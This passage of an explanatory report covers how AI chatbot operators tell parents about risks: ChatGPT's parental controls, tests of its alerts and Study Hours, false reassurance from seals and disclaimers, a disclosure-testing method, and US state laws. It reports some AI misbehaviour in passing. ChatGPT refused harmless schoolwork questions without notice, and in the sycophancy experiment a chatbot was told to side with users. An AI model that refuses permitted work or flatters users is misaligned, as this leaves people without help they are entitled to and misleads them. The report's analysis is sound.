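| Improve the model | On | Lets OpenAI use the teenager's chats to improve its models |
| Voice, image generation | On | Make these features available |
| Study mode, Study Hours | Off | Start new chats in a tutoring mode, always or at set times |
| Quiet Hours | Off | Block ChatGPT at set times |

A parent who links accounts and changes no settings gets alerts, but memory stays on and the teenager can use ChatGPT all night. A disclosure should therefore tell parents which setting deals with each risk, as well as how to link accounts.

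Linking accounts doesn't let parents read their teenager's chats. Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time, though OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does.

Parental controls on other general assistants often just turn the assistant on or off. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* reviews existing tools and reports that Google Family Link can turn Gemini on or off, and Microsoft Family Safety can block Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Apple's Screen Time can block Apple's AI features and their connection to ChatGPT. Amazon lets parents set and monitor content and time limits on the children's version of Alexa+, its voice assistant.

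Character.AI and Meta have restricted minors' access to their AI characters, which leaves parents less to do. Among toys, Grem and Bondu offer parents transcripts, but Miko 3 doesn't.

### How many parents use the controls

OpenAI's critics have asked how many families use its parental controls. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky listed the number of linked accounts among the things outsiders didn't know (*What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*). Drawing mainly on social media, they also argued that most families get no benefit from such controls, which people find confusing or never set up. The V-chip, a parental control built into televisions, had the same problem.

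To set up ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent needs an account and has to find the menu and send an invitation, which the teenager then has to accept. Families who share one account can't set them up. Parents with little time or confidence are the least likely to finish, so a disclosure that relies on settings will protect their children least.

OpenAI lets parents change some settings by asking ChatGPT, which removes one obstacle, but this doesn't work for Quiet Hours or Study Hours. Safer defaults would help more because they protect children whose parents do nothing, and California law requires some of these defaults. An operator should use the "what to do now" line for choices that depend on the family and turn the other protective settings on by default.

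### Whether alerts and study settings work

In one of two tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent account. They posed as four teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. All the conversations included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

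The institute also ran its standard mental health prompts over several weeks. Before the August launch, a linked account produced two alerts. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure, and the other came three days after it. After the launch, another account produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. In Common Sense Media's 2025 test, alerts often took more than 24 hours, so the alerts that do come seem to be arriving sooner.

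The institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. The evidence for this is thin, because it rests on four alerts, and the new accounts were free while the account used before the launch was paid. OpenAI also told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can start. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, but the institute doesn't say how many. The safer conclusion is that parents can't count on an alert after a first disclosure, particularly on the day they link accounts.

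News coverage made the result look more precise than it was. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) put both numbers in its headline, though it also reported that OpenAI disputed the findings. Two alerts in 450 prompts isn't a failure rate, because psychiatrists had judged that only 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, and one alert may cover many messages.

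Parents may also expect alerts that the company never promised. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) had people send risky prompts from a child's account and monitored the linked parent's inbox. They received some alerts about physical harm, pornography and health, but none about privacy, fraud, hate speech or malware. On its help page, OpenAI promises alerts only for serious self-harm concerns, signs of disordered eating, and accounts closed over violence. A parent who reads "safety alerts are on" can't tell that the alerts don't cover fraud. ChatGPT also often refused harmless schoolwork questions, such as ones about anatomy, without telling the parent.

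Teenagers can easily leave Study Hours. During the hours a parent has chosen, ChatGPT puts "@study" in front of each message, but a teenager can delete it. When testers deleted it, ChatGPT completed every assignment. With Study mode off, ChatGPT showed a reminder suggesting the mode in 91% of runs, but still did the homework in all 80 runs. OpenAI accurately describes Study Hours as setting how new chats start, but a parent could easily think they prevent a teenager from leaving Study mode.

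None of these settings applies if ChatGPT classifies the child as an adult. OpenAI says it estimates users' ages from their behaviour, but the accounts the institute registered as adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13. Checking the birth date on a child's account takes a minute and may help more than any other step.

### What parents want to see

In interviews for *Understanding Parents' Desires*, 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 also described how much they wanted to know about their child's chats. The researchers had an AI model write short exchanges between a child and a chatbot. Four other parents rated 66 of them on how realistic and concerning they were. The researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic and that the raters disagreed about, such as a child asking how to get round a school's website block. Each interviewed parent then looked at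 as many of the 12 as time allowed.

Twenty parents wanted an alert when something worrying came up, thirteen wanted full transcripts, and eight wanted summaries. Many named more than one option. Only one wanted to be present whenever the child used the chatbot. Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often, while parents of teenagers tended to prefer alerts. Each parent's preferences mostly stayed the same across examples, so a single choice at set-up, reviewed as the child grows, could suit most of them.

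The examples may have made parents want more oversight than they would in daily life, since each of the 12 had worried at least one earlier parent. Wanting oversight also doesn't mean a parent will provide it. Of the 21 parents whose child had used a chatbot, 11 had monitored or adjusted that use.

The researchers didn't interview any children. A few parents worried about their child's privacy, and some wanted to reduce monitoring with age so that an older child could seek help on a sensitive subject without fear that a parent would read the conversation. Others thought safety came first. A 16-year-old with an embarrassing health question might not ask it if a parent could see the transcript. Alerts limited to serious danger intrude less on privacy, but their usefulness depends on their accuracy.

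The *CHATBOT Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2026, would require family accounts for children and verifiable parental consent for teenagers. Its sponsors argue in the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) that parents should be able to limit harmful features and guide how chatbots interact with their children.

Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, argues against the act for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Under the act, companies would have to offer parents of teenagers a full record of conversations and tools to analyse them, whether the child was 13 or 17. Mullin argues that the stored chats would attract hackers and people in legal disputes, and that someone in a divided family could misuse them. Companies would also probably check everyone's age more strictly, and so collect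 more personal data. EFF does not object to families choosing a service with accounts that give parents this access.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, agrees that families differ but calls for legislation to give parents easy tools for adjusting features to their own child. The interviews support the view, shared by both groups, that families differ, but they don't show whether providing these tools requires a law. An operator can offer alerts, summaries and transcripts as separate choices, suggest one for each age, and show the child which is on.

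All of these options assume that the parent is safe to tell. One of the institute's invented teenagers, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, and can't use OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which lets adults name someone to notify in a crisis. Unlinking could also be dangerous, because the parent gets a notice. OpenAI does have trained staff review self-harm and eating concerns before it sends an alert, and it leaves the conversation out of the alert. Operators of products for younger children should let a second adult, such as a grandparent or school counsellor, receive alerts, and should never send a child's report of abuse to the person accused.

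### When parents need each fact

| Moment | Open decisions | Facts that belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Allow, wait or decline | The gravest failure, children who shouldn't use the product alone, what the controls require, how to get a refund |
| Account set-up | Settings and supervision | Each default, what each setting doesn't cover, when alerts start, whether the child can undo it |
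| After a change | Keep, adjust or stop | What is different, any failure that became more common, any setting that needs a new choice |
| When an alert fires | What to do in the next hour | The kind of concern, when the chat took place, the chance of a false alarm, what to ask, whom to call |

OpenAI updated a help article to mention the delay after linking accounts only when the institute raised it in its review. The set-up screen is a better place to disclose the delay, because a worried parent may link accounts on the evening they most need an alert.

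Product changes can undo a choice a parent made months earlier. ChatGPT completed about 80% of the institute's test assignments with Study mode off before the August launch, and all of them afterwards. The model may have changed in the same period, so the new features may not be the cause. Either way, a parent who had approved ChatGPT for homework in July had reason to review that decision in September. A child's 18th birthday can also undo a parent's choices. When OpenAI identifies a linked user as 18, it notifies both the parent and the user, then removes the parental controls and stops the alerts.

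The alerts the institute received after the launch identified the concern but not the time of the conversation. Parents need to know when the conversation happened to judge whether the child is in danger now or was upset last night. OpenAI advises parents who get an alert to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgment and help them reach someone they trust or a crisis line. If the child may be in immediate danger, parents should call emergency services. The alert should include these instructions, because few parents will search for a help page at that moment.

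### Working out what remains for the example tutor

The operator has to test a parent's action to state what risk remains after it. In an example with invented figures, the operator repeats its analysis of the 600 conversations that mention self-harm, this time with a linked parent account. The tutor sends an alert in 480 of them, or 80%. As before, it fails to point the user to help in 18.

If the two safeguards failed independently, both would fail in 3% × 20% = 0.6% of conversations, or about 4 of the 600. The operator finds that both failed in 12, or 2%. Both safeguards depend on recognising what the child means, so a vague hint tends to make them fail together. Multiplying the two rates would have understated the remaining risk more than threefold.

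The operator should also calculate how many alerts will be false. Suppose 10,000 children have 80,000 conversations a month, of which 50 mention self-harm. If the tutor detects 80% of those, it sends 40 correct alerts. If it also sends an alert in 1 of every 1,000 other conversations, it sends about 80 false ones, so two-thirds of all alerts are false. The operator can have staff check alerts first, though this causes some delay. It should still tell parents that an alert is a reason to ask their child about it and doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

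### The example tutor's page for parents

The full page, with every detail invented, reads as follows.

> This notice tells parents of 11- to 13-year-olds what can go wrong with the tutor and what they can do. We tested this version in November 2026, in English only. Do not let your child use the tutor alone if they have recently harmed themselves or talked about suicide.

| Problem | How often | What it looks like | What to do now | What remains |
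|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help offered after a mention of self-harm | In our tests, when a child mentioned self-harm, the tutor failed to say where to find help in 3 out of every 100 conversations. We ran 600 tests. | A friendly reply that goes back to the homework | Agree with your child which adult to turn to. Link your account and turn on alerts. | In 2 out of every 100 such conversations, the tutor offered no help and sent no alert. |
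| Wrong answers | A child who asks 80 questions a month will get one or two wrong answers on average. | A confident explanation that disagrees with the textbook | Ask your child to check answers against the textbook. | Your child will miss some mistakes. |
| Sexual content | We found no sexual content in 300 tests, but 300 tests are too few to rule it out. | A sexual or romantic remark | Look through the chat history together. Report anything sexual. | You would see it only after your child had. |
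| Stored chats | We keep every chat for a year. | Names, worries and school details in the chat history | Choose "delete after 30 days" in settings. | A leak could still expose newer chats. You can't review deleted ones. |

> Alerts start three hours after you link accounts. Alerts can be wrong, so start by asking your child how they are. In an emergency, call the emergency services. To report a reply, press the flag beside it. Staff will answer within two working days. You can cancel in settings and get a refund for the first 30 days.

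The page is too long for a shop listing or the first screen of an app. The listing should include the warning about using the tutor alone, the self-harm result and the refund terms. The set-up screen can show the first three problems, with a button beside each action to open the relevant setting. The row on stored chats can appear next to the deletion setting. The whole page should stay available in the parent's settings.

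The operator's draft also warned that "answers may reflect biases in the training data". The operator cut this line because it doesn't tell parents which answers to check, and no setting affects the bias. The operator should still test for bias. If it found, for example, that the tutor marked down essays by children who speak another language at home, it could disclose that and suggest that a teacher review the marks.

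The warning at the top of the page first read "the tutor may not respond appropriately to children with mental health difficulties", which left parents to guess what to do. Alerts and an agreed adult reduce the risk for most children, but a child who has recently self-harmed is more likely to raise the subject, and so more likely to have one of the 2 in 100 conversations in which both safeguards fail. Having an adult in the room is the only listed action that covers those conversations. Even then, the child may hide a thought from the parent and type it into another chatbot later, so the parent also needs a doctor or counsellor to turn to.

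## False reassurance and how to test for it

False reassurance is a belief that a product is safer than it is, caused by the disclosure, seal or safety feature itself. The example tutor's page asks parents to link their account and turn on alerts. A parent who does so may stop asking how the child is getting on, and will then not hear about a problem if an alert fails. Parents can understand every line of a notice and still be falsely reassured, so an operator has to test for false reassurance separately from comprehension.

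### Parents who relax behind a safety cap

In 1972, the US Food and Drug Administration required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The economist Kip Viscusi found in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that the caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisoning rates. Meanwhile, the trend in children swallowing painkillers turned sharply upward. Viscusi attributed this to parents becoming less careful. Some left the caps off because they were hard to open, and others left bottles within reach because they thought the caps were childproof. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* links the same carelessness to more poisonings from related products that had no safety caps.

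Later evidence is more favorable to the caps. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated in *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993) that they may have saved about 700 children. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a medical review, reports that fatal medicine poisonings among children under five fell by nearly 45%. These findings can be consistent with Viscusi's, because his concern poisonings rather than deaths. A cap that slows a child down may give an adult time to step in before the child swallows a fatal dose.

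The review also notes that more than half of child poisonings involve child-resistant packs. That is weak evidence of carelessness, since once most medicines come in such packs, many poisonings would involve them even if parents were no less careful. But *Comparing closure compliance and ease of use for consumer product packs* cites research finding that some adults do leave the packs open and within reach. Caps probably saved lives overall, even though some parents became less careful.

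Parents who supervise less because of a safety feature can leave their child less safe overall, depending on how well the feature works. Suppose a parent who regularly reads the example tutor's chat history would spot half of all mentions of self-harm, and alerts catch 80% (both figures are invented). A parent who turns on alerts and stops reading would still learn of more mentions than before. If alerts caught only 40%, the same parent would learn of fewer. Parents can't tell which case they are in. ChatGPT's alerts, for instance, arrived in some tests and not in others.

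### Seals that attract weaker applicants

A seal can mislead if the companies that apply for it are worse than those that don't. Edelman (2009) tested this on about half a million popular websites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*. SiteAdvisor, a web safety company, had used software to check the sites for problems such as sending junk mail or offering programs bundled with adware. Of 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy certifier, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal.

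A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites carry it more often than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. By one report, it had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. The share of its members that were untrustworthy also seems to have risen, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so this trend is less certain than the main result.

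TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both accounts could be true, because TRUSTe's rules dealt with privacy and didn't ban adware or limit how many emails a site could send. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, measured what visitors would object to, not what TRUSTe had certified. Visitors who took the seal to mean that a site was safe were misled even if TRUSTe applied its rules correctly.

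BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, did better. It required members to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy. But its advantage over uncertified sites could be due to chance, and the programme stayed small and later closed to new applicants. Anyone judging a safety badge for chatbots should ask how many applicants fail, who does the testing, and whether the badge covers the failures parents care about.

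### One good sign taken for the whole

A shopper who sees "organic" on a packet of biscuits may assume they are low in calories. Psychologists call this a halo effect: one good attribute improves people's opinion of everything else. A line such as "all chats are encrypted" could similarly improve parents' opinion of the example tutor's other safeguards, although encryption does not affect how it answers a child in distress.

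de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found a similar effect with labels certifying "trustworthy AI". In three experiments, a simple label made people think the AI was more competent, feel more warmly towards it and intend to use it more. It also reduced trust in systems without a label, which could hurt a safe product from a small company that can't afford certification. The researchers present the label's effect as a benefit. But they varied the label and not the quality of the system behind it, so their results can't separate deserved trust from false reassurance.

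Labels don't always have this effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites earlier studies in which labels didn't change trust, in one case perhaps because people didn't know what the label meant.

The existence of a document can also reassure people. In a 2014 quiz by the Pew Research Center, 52% of US internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. The question was true-or-false, so the figure may include people who were only guessing. The belief is risky. One TRUSTe-certified site had a policy that allowed it to share email addresses, and a single address given to it received 485 messages a week. Another company, which TRUSTe had cleared after complaints, sold the details of 7.2 million users despite promising in its policy not to.

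The example tutor's page could falsely reassure a parent, who might glance at a long table of test results and conclude that such a thorough company must have a safe product.

### What AI disclaimers change

Most chatbots carry a short warning that they are AI or can make mistakes. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment on such warnings, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 adults discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that was instructed to take the user's side. Some people saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second said that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added to the second that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

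The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but didn't reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. The margins of error were wide enough that small benefits remain possible. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may give "a false sense of protection". Even a parent who never uses the chatbot could see the banner on a child's screen and wrongly assume that the child will discount the flattery.

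Warnings about errors have a mixed record. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students diagnostic advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that contradicted their own first answer. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. But they seldom followed the advice even without a warning, so a warning could do little to make them more careful. An 11-year-old doing fractions may be much more willing to accept an answer.

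In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a disclaimer under fairer conditions by giving 400 online workers equal amounts of good and bad AI advice. A reminder to verify the advice helped people follow more of the good advice and less of the bad on logic questions, but not on a task that involved estimating quantities.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed this field and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while descriptions of where an AI tends to fail looked more promising. In one study it cites, such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. That supports telling parents "the tutor often gets fractions wrong", if tests show this, instead of "AI can make mistakes".

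A disclaimer may even raise trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), some of the 52 participants took a warning about AI's limits as a sign of honesty, and one became more confident in the information because of it. This evidence comes from open-ended comments by a small, highly educated group, so it shows only that the reaction occurs. The study's ratings are less informative, because participants scored the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when it was in bold. People evidently can't report reliably how much a warning affected them, so a test has to measure what they do.

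Parents may be harder to reassure than these adults. In the interviews for *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*, most parents wanted built-in guardrails, but assurances of safety weren't enough to win their full trust. They also wanted notifications and the ability to limit how freely the AI could talk. But interviews about safety put parents on their guard, and the same parents might think less about safety when signing up for a homework app.

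### Too much alarm and too many warnings

A disclosure that frightens parents away from a sound product also does harm. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, ran an experiment in which people could delegate decisions to an AI chosen from a pool of good and bad systems. Those who saw each system's accuracy avoided the bad ones at high rates, though less successfully when most of the pool was bad. Those who also saw a data-quality score had all the information they needed to choose well, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% of what they could have earned by always delegating.

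ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports an experiment in which an "AI-generated" label made true social media posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. In the experiment, 433 people in China rated posts about food safety and disease. These were text posts on one platform, so the effect may not carry over to chatbots.

The main danger of alarming parents is that their children will use the product in secret. The evidence is indirect. Many US teenagers who ran into a school block on AI switched to their own device, and restrictive labels can make a product more attractive. A child who gets around a frightened parent's ban also has a reason to keep quiet when something goes wrong. A warning should therefore tell parents what to do if they refuse the product, such as ask what the child will use for homework instead.

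Parents and children also stop noticing warnings that they see too often (warning fatigue, or alarm fatigue). The example tutor gets 1 answer in 50 wrong. If it printed "this may be wrong" under every answer, a child who asks 80 questions a month would see 80 warnings, about 78 of them under correct answers (figures invented), and would soon learn to ignore them. Bo, Wan and Anderson suggest showing disclaimers only when error rates are particularly high. For the tutor, that might mean a prompt to check the textbook on the two or three topics where tests found the most mistakes.

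There is little direct evidence on how fast this happens with AI. The newsletter post *a label does not change behavior* mentions a 2026 study in which AI labels on social media influenced sharing much less after eighteen days, but it doesn't identify the study. Most of the experiments above lasted a single session, so they probably show warnings at their most effective.

### A test with a sound product and a faulty one

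To detect false reassurance, an operator has to compare parents' decisions about a product that deserves trust with their decisions about one that doesn't. It can't detect it by asking parents whether they like a disclosure or feel informed by it. California law requires testing interfaces with parents, but any operator can run the following test before publishing a disclosure.

1. **Recruit parents across reading levels.** Use schools, libraries and community groups as well as online panels, and give everyone a short reading test. Education is a poor substitute for one, and volunteers tend to have a lot of it. About nine in ten participants in the first experiment by de Almeida and colleagues had a degree.
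2. **Prepare two versions of the product.** They should look the same in the shop but have different test results. For the example tutor, the sound version fails to offer help in 3 of every 100 conversations that mention self-harm, and the faulty version fails in 30 (figures invented).
3. **Assign parents at random.** Each parent sees one version, with no disclosure, with the proposed disclosure, or with any seal the operator is considering. The disclosure must give the true results for that version. The faulty version should carry the seal only if the certifier would really have approved it.
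4. **Measure understanding.** Ask parents to explain each risk in their own words, without telling them whether they are right.
5. **Record the decision.** Ask whether they would allow their own child to use the product, alone or with an adult. Don't mention safety before this question, because doing so would make every group more careful.
6. **Record settings.** Give parents who allow the product a working copy of the set-up screen and log what they change. Don't rely on what they say they would change.
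7. **Explain the experiment.** Tell parents at the end which results were invented, so that nobody leaves with a false belief about a real product.

The operator should decide what counts as passing before it sees any results. A reasonable rule is that the disclosure must lower the share of parents who allow the faulty version without greatly lowering the share who allow the sound one.

### The example tutor's results

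The results below are invented. The last column shows the share of all parents in each group who allow the faulty version and leave alerts off.

| What parents saw | Allow the sound version | Allow the faulty version | Difference | Allow the faulty version with alerts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 54% |
| Proposed disclosure | 75% | 30% | 45 points | 15% |
| Seal | 80% | 78% | 2 points | 74% |

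Without a disclosure, parents can't tell the versions apart, so the same share allows each. The disclosure makes parents less likely to allow the faulty version and more likely to allow the other. The seal makes parents more likely to allow either version, and the rise from 60% to 78% for the faulty one is false reassurance. Parents who saw the seal also changed fewer settings, as the lulling effect would predict.

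If the operator had tested only the sound version, it would have chosen the seal, which persuaded 80% of parents, compared with 75% for the alternative. A marketing team that measures sign-ups would make the same mistake.

Bo, Wan and Anderson summarise such results by dividing the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people do no better than chance at telling good from bad. The equivalent here is the share allowing the sound version divided by the share allowing the faulty one. This ratio is 1 with no disclosure, 2.5 with the disclosure and about 1.03 with the seal.

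The total number of wrong decisions can hide the difference. Suppose nine in ten tutors on the market are sound. Of 1,000 parents who see the disclosure, 225 wrongly refuse a sound tutor and 30 wrongly allow a faulty one, a total of 255 mistakes. Of 1,000 who see the seal, 180 wrongly refuse and 78 wrongly allow, a total of 258. The totals are almost equal, but more than twice as many parents allow a faulty tutor when they see the seal. Refusing a sound tutor usually harms a child less than using a faulty one, so the operator should report the two kinds of mistake separately.

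### How many parents the test needs

The number depends on the smallest change the operator wants to detect. Suppose that 60% of parents understand the current notice and the operator hopes a new one will raise this to 75%. With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real, the number of parents in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 149.

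The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much answers vary by chance, and 0.15 is the rise the operator wants to detect. About 150 parents per group is enough, or 900 for the six groups in the table.

Groups of 150 parents could also detect the seal's 18-point effect on the faulty version, since detecting an effect of that size takes about 100 parents per group, but they would usually miss a smaller one. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take nearly 1,500 parents per group. The disclosure could therefore be making several parents in every hundred less careful even if a test with 150 per group shows "no significant false reassurance". The operator should publish the range of effects that the test couldn't rule out.

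Averages can also hide a failure among parents who read slowly. If they make up a third of each group, each group has only 50 of them, too few to detect a 15-point rise reliably. An operator that can't afford a larger test could recruit 150 slow readers for each of the two most important groups, the one that sees the faulty version with the disclosure and the one that sees it without.

### What parents do months later

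A test like this measures one decision on one day. It can't show whether parents still have alerts switched on months later, whether they have stopped reading the chat history, or whether a child who was refused the tutor has moved to another chatbot. The lulling effect is particularly hard to catch because parents relax gradually while nothing seems to go wrong. Viscusi found it in poisoning rates recorded after child-resistant caps were introduced, and a single session in which parents handled a bottle would probably have missed it.

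The decision in the test is also hypothetical, and parents may be stricter when a researcher is watching than when a child is asking for help with homework due the next day. Even sincere intentions may not last, as the follow-up to the flu vaccine experiment suggested.

The operator can fill part of this gap after launch by following a group of consenting parents. It could record how often they open the chat history before and after turning on alerts, and ask them after three and six months what their child uses for homework. If parents check less often once alerts are on, the operator should compare what the alerts catch with what those parents used to notice themselves. Parents who feel reassured may be the least likely to answer, so the operator should also record how many drop out and what their settings were at the time.

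## Legal duties, audits and updates

An operator that tests its notice on parents and follows up with them for months goes further than US state laws require. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), a comparison by lawyers, found that all twelve require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis help. Ten add protections for minors, generally including parental controls. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

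The notice that every state requires is unlikely to change much, since a plain AI banner had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and how they inform parents of the risks. The inquiry gathers information but doesn't oblige the companies to publish a notice.

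### California's warning and its referral counts

California's SB 243, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), already requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The warning has to appear in the app, the browser or anywhere else people use the chatbot. But operators owe it to the user, so a child may be the only person who sees it. They don't have to explain which minors are at risk, or why. Every companion chatbot can carry the same sentence, so parents can't use it to compare chatbots.

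From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and a state office will publish the data. These counts will be hard for parents to interpret because the law doesn't require operators to report how many conversations called for a referral. Suppose 600 of the example tutor's conversations in a year mention self-harm and the tutor misses 18 of them (figures invented). Its operator reports 582 referrals. A worse tutor that misses 180 of 600 would lead its operator to report 420, but the operator of a good tutor with fewer users could also report 420.

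### New York's twelve banned features

New York went beyond notices with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not provide to users under 18 from January 1, 2027. For example, a chatbot may not suggest that it is human, flatter a child, offer personal opinions or encourage a child to keep chats secret. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and must run a website for complaints. The law does not require operators to tell parents anything.

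To count as a companion chatbot in California, a product must be able to meet a user's social needs. New York's law covers almost any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, except customer service bots and some tools that can only discuss a narrow topic. The example tutor has open-ended chat, so New York's law almost certainly covers it.

Some of the bans would affect the tutor in ways its operator might not expect. A chatbot must not imply a professional relationship with the user, so the tutor might break the law by calling itself "your tutor". It also must not use personal matters that a child mentioned in an earlier session. This second ban should limit emotional dependence, but it could also stop the tutor from connecting hints of self-harm across sessions.

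The twelve bans don't clearly cover the tutor's most serious fault. New York forbids a chatbot to encourage a child not to seek help, but the tutor sometimes fails to mention help at all. An earlier New York law addresses this by requiring companies to detect users who show signs of suicidal thoughts and refer them to a crisis centre, according to the public radio station WSHU (2025). Companies must also remind users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human.

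### What Adam's Law requires

California's SB 1119 sets the most detailed duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and most of the duties below begin on July 1, 2027. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking service, reproduces the enacted text.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and take reasonable measures against them. The assessment must summarise any test results for four kinds of "covered harm": physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusion on privacy, and illegal discrimination. This list would usually exclude wrong answers and homework done for the child, although parents whose children use the tutor may care about both.

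An operator that allows children must publish a child safety policy and set four defaults that only a parent can change:

- memory of earlier conversations is off, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and over
- push notifications are off
- one continuous session lasts at most an hour
- total chat time is at most two hours a day

If no parent links an account, the default settings stay in place. This protects children whose parents never open the settings, as long as the operator knows the user is a child. An operator must either determine users' ages or apply the child protections to everyone. A child who borrows a parent's account could still get the adult version.

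The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from behaving in fourteen listed ways, such as diagnosing an illness, simulating romantic interest or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. By January 1, 2028, and every two years after that, the operator must test the interface with representative samples of parents and children to check whether they can find and use the safety features. The test doesn't have to measure whether parents understand the risks or make better decisions.

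Under the enacted text, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It must notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. News coverage has overstated this duty. CalMatters reported that an operator will have to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A notice that promised parents an alert because "the law requires it" would falsely reassure them.

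SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap between the old duties and the new ones. It deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no delayed start, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before most of the replacement rules. The general warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors remains in force.

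### What parents can learn from each document

| Document under SB 1119 | Who can see it | What a parent would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The operator and its auditor | Nothing, unless the operator chooses to publish it |
| Child safety policy | Anyone, on the operator's website | Which protections exist, but not how often they fail |
| Reminders and tutorials about parental controls | Parents | Which settings they can change |
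| Record of interface design decisions | The operator and its auditor | Nothing directly |
| Full audit report | The operator; the Attorney General on request, for cause | Nothing |
| Summary of the audit | Anyone, on the operator's website | The auditor's results in outline |

The child safety policy is the document most likely to mislead parents. In it, the example tutor's operator could truthfully write that the tutor refers children who mention self-harm to a crisis line, without disclosing that it fails to do so in 3% of such conversations. The operator would have to summarise that test result in its risk assessment, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment.

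The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot's release if that is later, with another every two years. The operator must post a "high-level summary" of the report within 90 days of receiving it. That summary could be useful if it gave failure rates, but the auditor examines whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them. An operator with careful procedures might therefore get a good audit for a chatbot that still fails often.

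The operator also sends a summary to the Attorney General, who can request the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. State lawmakers justify this as protecting companies' proprietary information. There are good reasons not to publish a full report, which could contain security details or children's conversations, but they don't apply to a table of failure rates with the number of tests behind each one.

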